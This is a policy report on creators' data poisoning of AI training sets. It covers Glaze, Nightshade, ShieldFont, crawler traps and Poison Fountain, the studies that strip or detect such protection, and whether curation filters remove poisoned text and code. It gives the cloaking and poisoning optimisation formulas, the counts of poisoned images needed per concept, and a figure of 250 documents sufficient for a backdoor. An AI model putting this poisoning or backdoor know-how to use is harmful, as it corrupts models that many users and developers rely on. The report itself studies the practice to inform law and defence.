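# Should creators be allowed to poison AI training data?

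## What creators do to training data, and what has to be decided

Data poisoning means deliberately placing altered or false material where it may become training data (the text, images, code or sound from which an AI model learns), so that the model learns something wrong. Security researchers have mostly studied it as an attack on a model's developer, but in the last few years creators have started using it too. Illustrators alter the pixels of their pictures, website owners feed invented pages to the programs that copy their sites, and some writers publish text whose underlying code differs from what readers see. Protective poisoning is poisoning that creators do in or around their own work to deter or penalise training without permission. Other creators withhold or delete their work instead.

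Legislators, courts and the platforms that host creative work may all have to decide whether to tolerate data poisoning. They need to know how a published work gets into a model, because that determines what a creator can still influence and who else gets hurt.

### From web page to model

Any visitor can open a picture on a portfolio site, and so can a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and stores what it finds. Some crawlers belong to AI companies, while others collect pages for shared collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. LAION-5B, a well-known image collection, is an open list of more than 5.8 billion images. LAION has said that it only indexes links and stores no images. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, relied on LAION-5B, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025). An artist may never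 have dealt with, or heard of, the company that uses the work.

The next step is curation, which turns crawled pages into a training set. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence for text, in which software extracts the main text of each page, identifies its language, applies rules of thumb about quality and then removes near-duplicates. Code goes through further checks on its licence and structure. The remaining data is used for pretraining, the first and very large round of training on general data. Later, smaller rounds, called fine-tuning, adapt the model, perhaps to a task or to one illustrator's style.

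Nightshade, a free University of Chicago program for poisoning one's own pictures, cannot affect images that companies have already collected, only those they scrape afterwards. Shawn Shan, lead student author of the Nightshade paper, confirmed this to Keegan in *Meet Nightshade* in November 2023. Creators also have little control over which developers are affected by poison on a public page. Whoever compiles the page into a shared dataset passes the poison on to every developer who uses that dataset, including a university group or a small company that would have asked permission first.

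### Why an opt-out depends on the crawler

Creators can object to training through machine-readable signals. The oldest is robots.txt, a file at the root of a website that lists the parts that crawlers should stay out of. The protocol dates from 1994 and began as a guideline with no contractual force (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026, *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*). Newer proposals let website owners refuse AI training specifically, such as ai.txt and the content signals of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites.

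All of these are statements, and they work only if the crawler's operator programs it to fetch the file, read it and comply. *terms.txt* (2026) describes robots.txt as "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system". Hutiri and colleagues cite measurements in which bots complied less as the rules became stricter, many bots rarely checked the file, and malicious ones posed as bots with wider access. In August 2025 Cloudflare documented that Perplexity, an AI search company, was using undeclared identities and rotating networks to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler.

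The signal may also not be the creator's own. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) describes how a site owner may write the site's robots.txt file, copy it from somewhere, switch on a setting or just choose a platform that comes with one. It cites an earlier estimate that content management systems and search-optimisation tools generate at least 10% of all robots.txt files. An illustrator who posts on someone else's platform usually cannot edit the file. So the absence of an opt-out is poor evidence that the creator agreed, and an opt-out does not prove that the creator personally objected. Any rule that allows poisoning only after an opt-out has to account for both problems.

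### What artists say they want

Late in 2022 the Concept Art Association held an online town hall about image generators. Greg Rutkowski, whose paintings illustrate fantasy games, had learned from fans that people were using his name as a prompt. A search for his name now turned up what he called "Fake works, signed by my name". Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, offered to help. One of his ideas was to trace how much of an artist's work had gone into a model, so that the artist could claim a share of the profit. The host, the painter Karla Ortiz, said she would love a tool that made bananas come out whenever someone put her name in a prompt. Zhao's laboratory went on to build Glaze, which hides an artist's style from a model, and then Nightshade.

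Artists also complain about losing work. Mignon Zakuga, who paints book covers, told Scientific American that would-be clients had left her waiting list and used AI-generated images instead, often ones that resembled her style (*Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*). Zakuga now treats every new picture with both programs, although a single image can take hours and she can sometimes see the changes.

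Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024. The artists repeatedly raised consent, and some called model training "theft". One no longer posts work online and shares it only from person to person, having concluded that nobody can be sure a company respects an opt-out. Another thought that asking permission would make generative AI "a lot more ethical" but still worried about what people would make with it. A third wished artists would put their energy into workers' rights in the creative industries. The volunteers leaned against AI, though the recruiters had invited both views, and only one lived mainly from art. The interviews are good evidence of what these artists object to, but not of how many creators agree with them.

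### Four motives

People who interfere with training data are after different things, and the same tool can serve all of them.

Zakuga is mostly protecting her own work. An artist with this motive wants her pictures to be useless for imitation and doesn't need the model to get worse. If a developer detects the altered pictures and throws them out, she has got what she wanted. Shan told Keegan that when companies filter out poisoned images, they remove exactly the data that artists did not want them to use.

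Creators who want payment or consent, rather than just protection, use the damage as a threat, so it has to be large enough for a company to prefer a licence. Zhao has argued that poisoning could push developers to pay for image rights by making unlicensed data slower and costlier to use, and Shan spoke of giving companies and artists a reason to work together. Shan also accepted that there might be "some collateral damage" and thought it was justified. Although the aim is only a deal, this approach puts more people at risk than protection does. One advantage is that creators no longer have a reason to poison the data once the company pays or asks for consent.

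Poisoning can be a form of protest. Taylor and colleagues note that fan-fiction writers have deliberately written sexually explicit stories as a poisoning campaign. One artist they interviewed liked poisoning tools because generators trained on spoiled data might produce something nobody expected, a reason that has little to do with defence. A protest can succeed without degrading any model, provided people hear about it, so secret poisoning is hard to justify as protest.

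Someone who poisons data to stop AI development is trying to damage the model itself, regardless of whose work it was trained on. A licence fee would not satisfy them, and a filter that removes the poison defeats their effort. Harm to users is also hard to dismiss as a side effect, because poisoning makes a model less attractive only by making it work badly for some of them.

A creator can have several of these motives at once, and outsiders can rarely prove which one was at work. Zakuga, for example, would presumably be glad of both protection and payment. A rule based only on motive would reward whoever told the most convincing story, so the rule has to depend mainly on what a person did and where, with motive used as evidence of how far they meant to go.

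### How common the practice is

Nightshade was released on 18 January 2024 and was downloaded more than 250,000 times in five days, Artnet News reported. By March 2025, it had more than 2 million downloads and Glaze, released in March 2023, had more than 5 million, according to Chicago magazine. In June 2025, the University of Cambridge gave a combined figure of almost nine million. These counts probably overstate how many artists use the tools, because one artist may download several versions, and plenty of people presumably try a program once and give up when it takes hours.

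Refusal is much more common than sabotage. Of 3,312 anti-AI actions that Zhang and colleagues identified in Reddit posts, only 4.6% involved data poisoning; most of those aimed at training data were image cloaking, small changes that hide a picture's style or content from a model. They also note that more than a million Cloudflare customers were blocking AI crawlers by July 2025. Between April 2023 and April 2024, according to *terms.txt*, robots.txt restrictions grew from covering almost none of the text in the audited training collections to covering more than 5% of it, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

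Creators affect other people even when they only block AI crawlers and don't poison any data. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that in May 2025, 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. If crawlers obey, the text left for training shifts towards less reliable publishers. The study did not test whether this makes models worse.

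### ShieldFont, a tool for text

Writers have had fewer tools than illustrators. In July 2026, the Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio and the Copenhagen type foundry Playtype released ShieldFont, a free web font. The page's source code contains altered words, but the font displays the original ones, so people read the original text while crawlers that store the code collect the altered version. According to Posch (2026), in *ShieldFont*, about a quarter of the words are changed. In the makers' own tests, 55.8% of the altered passages no longer made the same factual claim, according to Creative Bloq's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI*.

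In ShieldFont's *Live demo*, the crawler's version of a fictional blog post includes the phrase "why I beefed microwaving that". The makers call this version "a stale copy", which understates the change, since the altered text more often than not asserts something different from the original.

Seneda and Abrucio say theirs is "not an anti-AI project" and that they object to the idea that publishing amounts to consent. They saw companies bypass robots.txt and wanted an opt-out that would enforce itself. They concede that anyone who targets a particular site can break it by working out the substitutions. A crawler could instead read the page as displayed, which Posch expects to cost considerably more.

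The font does not distinguish AI companies' crawlers from other software. Search engines index the altered words. Screen readers for blind people would speak them, so the demo hides the shielded passage from screen readers and offers a button that reveals the real text, but only if JavaScript is on. One of Posch's readers, who has poor eyesight and relies on magnification and fixed fonts, complained of seeing the altered words with no explanation. This is third-party harm, which falls on people who neither took the creator's work nor trained the model, and it occurs before any model has learned from the text. Similar tools still keep appearing. *This free anti-AI font was designed to fool the bots* (Foley, December 2026) describes Sans AI, which looks like the typeface Courier and turns into nonsense when a crawler copies it.

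### Seven test cases

"Poisoning" covers acts that few people would judge alike. Seven cases keep them apart.

1. An illustrator deletes an online portfolio. Nothing false enters any dataset. If many illustrators do this together to put pressure on a company, it is a data strike.
2. An illustrator cloaks pictures before posting them, as Glaze does, so that a model cannot pick up the style.
3. An illustrator poisons the pictures, as Nightshade does, so that a model learns to confuse, say, cats with dogs. The damage now extends to a concept that every user of the model shares.
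4. A website owner sets a crawler trap, which feeds endless generated nonsense to crawlers that ignore the site's opt-out. The main purpose is to waste their time. LWN, a news site that has its own trouble with AI bots, warns that such traps may also catch search-engine crawlers that normally follow the rules.
5. A programmer or writer serves plausible but false code or facts from a personal site. ShieldFont belongs here, and so does Poison Fountain, a service that supplies faulty text and code for the purpose.
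6. Someone puts the same sort of material into a shared code repository or an encyclopedia, where people read it and build on it directly. Tampering with shared resources can be cheap: Zhang and colleagues cite work in which about $60 would have let an attacker poison 0.01% of a large image dataset.
7. Someone plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In research that the same authors cite, 250 documents were enough for models of up to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

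Hardly anyone would punish creators in the first case or defend them in the last. People disagree mostly about cases 3 to 5, where creators put material only in their own work or on their own sites, but that material may spread elsewhere.

### Toleration, restriction and a ban

A rule on poisoning has to state who may do what, and what follows if they do more.

Under toleration, creators may withhold, alter or falsify anything they publish in spaces they control, without warning anyone. This permits cases 1 to 5, and a developer who takes the material bears the loss. Anyone who goes further, by writing into other people's repositories or planting a backdoor, is subject to the general law and the repository's rules, with no special penalty for poisoning.

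Under restriction, creators may poison only their own work, in their own space, and under certain conditions. For example, the rule might require that a machine-readable opt-out already be in place, or forbid false content that could injure someone who relied on it. Creators are protected from claims as long as they meet the conditions, but become liable for the damage they cause if they break them.

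A ban forbids anyone from putting altered or false material on any site to make a model learn something wrong, whatever their motive and even if no model is harmed. Deleting a portfolio and blocking crawlers remain lawful, because a ban on poisoning creates no duty to supply data. A crawler trap might also be lawful if its owner meant only to slow crawlers down. But a ban worded this way would cover cloaking. Glaze works by making a model learn the wrong style, so the ban would apply to every picture Zakuga posts unless legislators wrote in an exception.

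## Judging whether image protection works

Whether legislators should exempt cloaking from a ban depends partly on how well it works. If Glaze reliably stops imitation, a ban without an exception would take valuable protection away from artists like Zakuga; otherwise, she is spending hours on each picture for very little. Nightshade, however, can hurt more people the better it works. The University of Chicago group behind both programs reported high success rates in its own tests. Since 2024, other researchers have found ways to strip this kind of protection from pictures, most recently with general image software that takes no special skill to use.

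### How Glaze hides a style

Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that an imitator needs only a general image model, as few as 20 of the artist's pictures, and under 20 minutes of fine-tuning on a cheap graphics card. The Glaze tool interferes with that fine-tuning.

An image model compares pictures by their features, which are numbers that capture things like objects, colours and brushwork. A component called a feature extractor computes these numbers from each picture. Two pictures that look alike to a person can have very different features, which makes cloaking possible.

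Glaze begins by choosing a target style, such as Van Gogh's oil painting. The target has to be far enough from the artist's own style for the mismatch to show, so the program measures how far the artist's features lie from those of known styles (1,119 of them in the tests) and picks at random from a band that is moderately distant. A style-transfer model, which repaints a picture in another style but keeps its subject and layout, then makes a version of the artwork in the target style. Nobody publishes this version. It only tells the program where to aim. Glaze searches for a small change to the original that brings its features close to those of the repainted version:

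minimise over δ: Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))), subject to |δ| < p

The original picture is x and the cloak is δ, so the artist posts x + δ. Ω(x, T) is the original repainted in the target style T. Φ is the feature extractor, and Dist is the distance between two sets of features. |δ| is the visible difference between the original and cloaked pictures, which the program estimates with the LPIPS measure, and p is the largest difference allowed. In practice, the program adds a penalty to the distance whenever |δ| exceeds p.

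Because the repainted version has the same subject and layout as the original, nearly all of the permitted change affects style. Earlier cloaks against face recognition shifted every feature, and they did little against style imitation even when the changes were visible. A cloak can also succeed by shifting the style only partway. Image models blend smoothly between styles, so a partial shift tends to produce an awkward mixture that is useless to the imitator.

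### What artists made of the results

The Glaze team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 and an open reproduction of OpenAI's DALL·E on the work of 195 historical painters and four current artists, who each supplied 26 to 34 unpublished pieces. Artists compared four originals with four imitations and rated how well the protection had worked. The success rate is the share who answered "successful" or "very successful". For the current artists on Stable Diffusion, it was 4.6% without Glaze and 94.3% with it. It was still 87.2% when Glaze protected only a quarter of an artist's pictures. Glaze also worked against Scenario.gg, a commercial service that trains imitation models for its customers, with a success rate of 92.5% for current artists.

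The raters were hardly neutral, since the team had found them through professional art circles, and 97% of the artists it surveyed expected AI imitation to make some artists' jobs less secure. The raters also counted an imitation that was just ugly as a success for Glaze, which seems fair because an imitator wants usable pictures. Glaze also did well in an automatic check. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with words, classified 96.4% of the imitations of current artists as outside the artist's genre when Glaze was used, compared with 2.4% when it wasn't.

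More than 92% of the artists were willing to post pictures despite the visible changes from cloaking at the strength used in the tests. Almost a third would have accepted a cloak four times as strong, which anyone can see.

Shan and colleagues also tried to defeat their own tool, Glaze, by adding noise, compressing the pictures and training the model to ignore cloaks, but its success rate stayed above 85%. Still, they wrote that they were "under no illusion" that Glaze would last, and that a later countermeasure might expose pictures cloaked today. They also conceded that Glaze does little for established artists, since an imitator can use older work already in circulation.

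### How Nightshade corrupts a concept

An artist who uses Glaze spoils an imitator's private copy of a model. Nightshade is for spoiling the base model that everyone uses. In the method that Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, set out, the user picks a concept, say "dog", and an unrelated false target, say "cat". An open image model generates some typical pictures of cats, which serve as anchors. The program then takes an ordinary photograph of a dog and alters it slightly until its features match those of a cat anchor:

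minimise over δ: D(F(xₜ + δ), F(xₐ)), subject to ‖δ‖ < p

In this formula, t is an accurate caption, such as "a photo of a dog", and xₜ is the ordinary picture it describes. xₐ is the anchor, δ is the alteration, F is the feature extractor and D is the distance between features. As before, ‖δ‖ is the visible difference and p is its limit, which the team set slightly higher than for Glaze.

The caption stays the same. Someone who checks the pair sees a dog with a caption about a dog, while the model receives the features of a cat with the word "dog". With enough such pairs in its training data, the model draws cats when asked for dogs. Posting ordinary pictures of cats with captions about dogs has the same effect, but it takes far more pictures, and a developer can easily filter out pairs that don't match.

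A few poisoned dog pictures can influence a model trained on a huge set because most of the set has nothing to do with dogs. LAION-Aesthetic, a commonly used subset of LAION-5B, has about 600 million captioned pictures, and the word "dog" appears in roughly 0.1% of the captions. More than 92% of the nouns each appear in under 0.04% of captions, or fewer than 240,000. The poisoned pictures only have to outweigh those of the concept they target and closely related ones. Ordinary dog pictures also vary so much that their effects on training partly cancel out, whereas the poisoned ones all push the model towards the same kind of cat.

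### How many pictures it takes

The team trained one model from scratch on a million captioned pictures. It also took three existing open models, Stable Diffusion 2, its successor SDXL and DeepFloyd, and trained each further on 100,000 new pictures. Across these models it attacked 121 concepts, which were objects and art styles. It measured success by how often CLIP assigned the resulting pictures to some other concept, and 185 people recruited online also judged pictures. With 50 poisoned pictures per concept, 70–80% of the output was wrong, and with 200, more than 84% was. Poison made with one model still worked at least 72% of the time on another. A model that had learned from 500 poisoned pictures still failed 84% of the time after training on 200,000 clean ones.

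Nightshade's reputation for needing only about 100 pictures comes from these tests, which used little new data by commercial standards. In the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed grew in proportion to the clean data, at about 2% of the pictures related to the concept. Applied to LAION-Aesthetic, that ratio gives about 1,400 poisoned pictures for "alien", 12,500 for "dragon" and nearly 400,000 for "portrait". The last two are rough, since the tests used at most 100,000 related pictures. Still, they suggest that one illustrator could do little to a common concept in a large model trained from scratch, and that poisoning even a rare one would require a group of artists who all chose the same false target.

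### Why the damage spreads

A model also converts words into numbers and places related words close together. Training that changes what the model draws for "dog" therefore changes what it draws for "puppy" and "husky". Shan and colleagues measured this effect on SDXL, grouping concepts by their distance from the poisoned one. The table shows the share of pictures that CLIP assigned to the wrong concept.

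| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in the group (average) | With 100 poisoned pictures | With 300 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

On this scale, "puppy" is 1.9 from "dog", "husky" is 3.5 and "wolf" is 6.2. Clean models get up to 8% wrong on the same test, so the last row shows no measurable damage.

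Poisoning one concept can also damage loosely related ones. When the team poisoned "fantasy art", the model's pictures of dragons changed, and so did its output when asked for a painting by Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy artist. Requests for Van Gogh came out normally. So an artist who poisons a genre may also alter what a model produces when asked for work by other artists in that genre who never agreed to it.

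The most alarming result came from poisoning 250 concepts at once, with 100 pictures for each. SDXL became worse at everything, including concepts nobody had attacked. Its score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, rose from 15.0 to 39.6; random noise scores 49.4. But the attack took 25,000 poisoned pictures. If the clean data was the same 100,000 pictures as in the other tests, a fifth of the training data in that update was poisoned. Creators are unlikely to reach close to that share of a commercial training set.

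### Cleaning the pictures before training

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2025) was the first serious challenge to these tools. It was first published in June 2024, about 15 months after Glaze came out. The team tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, against methods that take little effort. The method that drew the most attention, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to a protected picture and then reconstructs it with an upscaler, a program that enlarges pictures and fills in detail. Because the cloak is a delicate pattern, this largely removes it, and the imitator can then fine-tune a model on the reconstructed pictures. After a user study, the team concluded that people could easily bypass every tool it had tested and that the tools gave artists a "false sense of security".

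Glaze's developers had tried noise and upscaling, which had little effect on the protection. But in their tests, the imitator trained on the degraded pictures and repaired the imitations afterwards. Noisy upscaling repairs the pictures before training, so the model has much less of the cloak to learn from. A developer's own tests can only cover the attacks its staff think of.

In a published reply, the Glaze team confirmed that noisy upscaling significantly weakened the protection in version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. The team objected that the method removes the artist's own detail along with the cloak, which does the most damage to faces, textured work and high-contrast pictures. Art with flat colour and smooth surfaces is more vulnerable to the attack, especially in styles that base models have already learned well, such as anime and cartoons. The team later added results from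 the attackers' own code, which produced better pictures than the team's first attempt to reproduce the method.

In response, the Glaze team released version 2.1 with what it called "short term tweaks" and promised a stronger update later. The newest version on Glaze's home page is 2.2, and the only change announced there is support for newer graphics cards.

The two groups also disagree about whether an imperfect tool is worth releasing. The Glaze team compares its work to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers keep getting past them, and expects artists to cloak their pictures again as new versions appear. The comparison is weak because updating a virus scanner keeps the same computer protected, while updating a cloak does nothing for copies that imitators have already saved. The team's argument is stronger when applied to present harm, since an artist who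 is losing commissions now gains something from a cloak that works for a year.

### LightShed

Shan, one of Nightshade's developers, told Keegan that even a company that filters out poisoned pictures is doing what the artists wanted. But the filters his team tried worked poorly. The better ones caught just under half of the poisoned pictures and discarded 10% of the clean ones, which would be about 580 million pictures in a collection the size of LAION-5B.

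*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference, did much better. Nightshade is free, so anyone can run it on their own pictures and collect as many before-and-after pairs as they like. The researchers trained a detector on such pairs. On their test images, it recognised 99.98% of the Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms.

LightShed also removes the poison. Its neural network learns to ignore what a picture shows and reconstruct only the alteration, as *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. If the reconstruction contains enough signal, the program treats the picture as protected and subtracts the alteration from it. This undermines the fallback argument, because a developer who can clean a picture has no technical reason to leave it out, though there may be legal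 ones.

The LightShed team says it wants to help artists get stronger tools, and it gives its code only to researchers who ask for it. This restriction limits casual misuse, but a large AI company could build its own version from the published description.

### Where the poison acts

*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why such alterations are fragile. The researchers studied a light form of fine-tuning in which the model stays fixed and learns only what one new word means. These image models learn by removing noise added to pictures during training. The researchers found that poison has most of its effect when the noise is light, and that it draws the model's attention away from the object and across the whole image.

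The researchers' defence against poisoning compresses the pictures, trains the model only on versions with a lot of noise, and has it ignore the background. They scored how closely generated pictures resembled the real objects. Pictures from models trained on clean data scored 0.46, while those from models trained on poisoned data averaged 0.21 across six kinds of poison. The defence raised that average to 0.46.

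The six poisons did not include Glaze or Nightshade, though some of them attack the same part of the model as Glaze. The tests also used objects and ran on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model. A painter's style fills the whole picture, so ignoring the background may not help an imitator much. Without that step, compression and heavy noise still brought the score to 0.43.

### Tests with newer image models

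By 2026 an imitator no longer needed a specialised tool to remove image protection. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave general image models protected pictures and a plain request to remove the noise. They tested six protection schemes against four open models, including SD3 and FLUX, and OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator.

One test used 19 Van Gogh paintings protected by Mist. When a model was fine-tuned on the protected pictures, a classifier included Van Gogh in its top three guesses for 1.3% of the resulting imitations. That share rose to 74.6% when FLUX cleaned the pictures before fine-tuning, compared with 48.2% for an earlier specialised method. Van Gogh was the classifier's first guess for only 4.1% of the imitations made after FLUX cleaning, so either the recovery was incomplete or the classifier had trouble telling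 him from similar painters.

In a second test, which used pictures of cats, participants judged more than 80% of the results from pictures cleaned by GPT-4o to be better depictions of a cat than results from unprotected pictures. The study had only 15 participants, and they showed no significant preference between results from Mist-protected and unprotected pictures, so it is hard to tell how much protection there was to remove. They found LightShed's results clearly worse than those from unprotected pictures. This casts doubt on how well LightShed handles tools other than Nightshade, but doesn't affect the detection figures for Nightshade.

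Newer models were better at removing protection, which is more worrying for artists. On a tool that protects photographs of faces, SDXL recovered the person's identity in 64% of cases and the newer SD3 in 78%. Companies improve these models for reasons unrelated to cloaks, and old cloaks get weaker as a side effect. Pleimling and colleagues also tried to strengthen the face tool by designing its alterations with the cleaning step in mind, but the protection survived in only about three of 17 pictures.

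These tests did not cover Glaze or Nightshade, and there is no known 2026 test of either program on current image models. None of the studies shows damage to a deployed commercial model. The Nightshade team poisoned its own copies of open models, and the Scenario.gg test spoiled imitations made for that test but did not harm the service for other users.

### What a decision-maker may assume

This protection lasts a year or two at best against someone determined to remove it. Researchers published a working method against Glaze about 15 months after its release and one against Nightshade after about 17, and anyone working privately could have been quicker. Artists have only one chance to protect a picture, as Pleimling and colleagues point out, and an imitator can save the protected copy and wait for better software.

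A cloak probably still helps against a casual imitator who downloads some pictures and uploads them unaltered to a fine-tuning service, particularly if the work has a lot of texture. It helps much less against anyone willing to clean the pictures first, which may now take only a one-line request. A large company can train its own detector for Nightshade, so legislators should not assume that the program will damage a major commercial model. Small developers and volunteers who use unfiltered public datasets are more exposed, but they are not the ones most artists are angry with.

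How much a false sense of security harms an artist depends on what they would have done without the tool. In the Glaze survey, 53% of the artists who posted their work online had reduced or removed it because of AI imitation, or expected to. More than half of that group thought this would significantly hurt their careers. If the cloak fails, an artist who would have posted anyway loses some processing time and a little image quality, but one who posted only because of the cloak permanently loses control of work they would have kept offline.

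Hanna Foerster, LightShed's lead author, said in the University of Cambridge's announcement, "We must let creatives know that they are still at risk". Platforms that offer cloaking at upload should give artists that warning before their work goes online. Courts and legislators should not treat free cloaking tools as a reason to deny artists other remedies.

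## Judging whether poisoned text and code reach training sets

Anyone who wants to train on a cloaked picture has to clean it first. With text, developers already run every web page through filters, which may remove the poison along with the spam. Most text tools also leave the creator's own work unchanged and give the crawler either nonsense or fluent writing with mistakes in it. Filters treat these two kinds of text very differently.

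### Nonsense and plausible errors

In January 2025 a pseudonymous programmer called Aaron B. released Nepenthes, a trap for web crawlers. According to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, its pages load slowly on purpose and link only to more such pages, so a crawler that follows every link can get stuck indefinitely. The text comes from a Markov chain, a simple statistical model that picks each word to fit the few words before it, so whole pages are meaningless even though short stretches sound like English.

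Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* traces the project to Aaron B.'s discovery that Facebook's crawler had hit the site more than 30 million times. Aaron B. suggests that site owners can use the trap to hide real pages among fake ones or to waste an AI company's computing power. Aaron B. told 404 Media that releasing it was also an act of rage, because people have to "start causing real pain to those above".

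Gergely Nagy released a similar trap, iocaine, in the same month and described the first version as "purely about generating garbage". Its pages have titles and links but no article text. Nagy now presents iocaine mainly as a way to spare servers the load from crawlers, though the description still ends with an appeal to "make AI poisoning the norm".

Poison Fountain, launched around the start of 2026, supplies text and code that read normally but contain deliberate errors. A website owner passes a crawler's request on to the service, which generates a new document each time. In a statement that Futurism quoted in January 2026, its makers agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and add that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". One of them told The Register, a technology news site, that the project was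 a weapon. Their reasoning doesn't involve payment or consent, although a website owner who uses the service may care mainly about those.

Website owners don't choose the errors either. Between February and June 2026 the developer announced 11 new versions, and each took effect without the owners doing anything. An owner who joined in February could not have known what falsehoods their site would serve in June.

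### How many people are involved

The best evidence on these tools comes from Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. They collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, written between November 2022 and June 2026, and used a language model to pick out those describing a concrete action against AI. Only 151 of those, the 4.6% already mentioned, involved data poisoning. Fifty-nine of the 151 came from Poison Fountain's forum, where the developer wrote more than half of the posts.

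That percentage depends heavily on how poisoning is defined. The researchers mostly counted Nightshade as image cloaking, and adding all 465 posts that named it to the poisoning total would raise the share to as much as 19%. But the true share is probably smaller than either figure, because the initial keyword search was much better at finding posts that named tools than other posts. For example, it found only about 9% of posts about opting out.

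In anti-AI communities, 59% of posts about cloaking, poisoning and crawler traps only discussed the tools. Of 465 threads about nine tools of various kinds, 57 included a claim that someone had deployed one. Few people seem to be poisoning text, but a service like Poison Fountain doesn't need many people, because one developer can supply poisoned data to any number of websites.

### Checking the errors by hand

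Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 documents from Poison Fountain in August 2026 and checked 322 of them by hand. They marked a document as defective if it used a programming function that doesn't exist, misused a real one, stated something false or contained broken logic. They found at least one defect in 68.0% of the documents (66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text). In one news item, the Kansas City Royals, a real baseball team, play the nonexistent "Fort Worth Astros". One piece of code swaps two branches, so the program writes an empty value whenever there is real data to store.

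A developer would struggle to find these errors automatically. The team gave six language models the same instructions as the human annotators, and the best model's agreement with the human labels was 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans scored 0.92 with one another. The six did not include the strongest models available in 2026, so a well-funded company might do better. Searching for known errors doesn't help, because each error the annotators confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 documents.

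### From a website to a public archive

AI companies do not publish what their crawlers store, so Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl, which publishes its pages and supplies several well-known training sets. They started with 173 web addresses from Reddit and narrowed them to eight sites that users had publicly named as serving generated content. Then they downloaded every archived page from those sites and checked the contents.

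The archive contained material generated by three of the eight. Common Crawl captured it 704 times between January and June 2026, yielding 564 distinct documents. Of these, 495 came from Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's trap, and only 14 from Poison Fountain. The researchers excluded another 4,353 from two sites run by Iocaine's developer because no Reddit post had named those sites.

All of this material came from sites that belong to the tools' own developers. The one independent Poison Fountain site among the eight had no record in Common Crawl. Material from other sites was missing for ordinary reasons. One site blocked AI crawlers, for example, and another built its pages in the visitor's browser, so the archive stored them empty. The study shows that a crawler can collect such material but provides no evidence that volunteers' sites have contributed much of it.

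The captures also don't prove that Common Crawl's crawler ignored anyone's wishes. The Nepenthes site's robots.txt file bars crawlers from the download folders but not from the maze. Poison Fountain's own address returns poison for every request, including requests for robots.txt, so crawlers can't find any rules there. If legislators allowed poisoning only after an opt-out, neither site would currently qualify.

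The researchers then looked for the archived pages in FineWeb, a public training set built from Common Crawl. Its newest pages date from June 2025, so only the Nepenthes pages could have been in it. They searched for 36 captured Nepenthes pages in two crawls, which contain more than 443 million FineWeb documents, and found one. Part of it reads "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population". FineWeb's language filter had rated the page as English with 98.5% confidence.

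### What the filters keep

Reddit users disagree about whether the tools' output gets past the filters. In 11 of 43 threads with testable claims, users claimed that it does, and in 16 they expected that it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues tested this with four public curation pipelines. Three prepare text for the datasets FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline, and the fourth prepares code for the StarCoder2 family of models. The table shows how much of each kind of text got through.

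| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

DCLM-baseline's filters discard nearly all ordinary pages too, so the 0.1% doesn't show that they single out poison. Poison Fountain text survives more often than ordinary pages in the other two columns, mainly because most of the crawl isn't in English. Of the crawled pages that the language filter accepted as English, 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4. FineWeb's filters therefore remove Poison Fountain text more often than ordinary English pages, while C4's remove it slightly less often.

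None of the pipelines removed text because it was false. FineWeb's filters kept 1.6% of the Poison Fountain text written in the style of technical documentation, but only 0.3% of genuine documentation of similar length. A program that scores web pages for educational value rated Poison Fountain slightly above the text already in FineWeb. Three older poisoned datasets, which other researchers had shown to change a model's behaviour, survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of their clean originals. Filters like these check a document's form, such as its language, layout and repetition, which can be the same whether or not the text is true.

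Filtering did little to remove poisoned code. The StarCoder2 pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the hand-checked files, 66.5% were defective before filtering and 65.2% after. The pipeline checks for problems such as duplicates and odd formatting, but it doesn't run the code to see whether it works.

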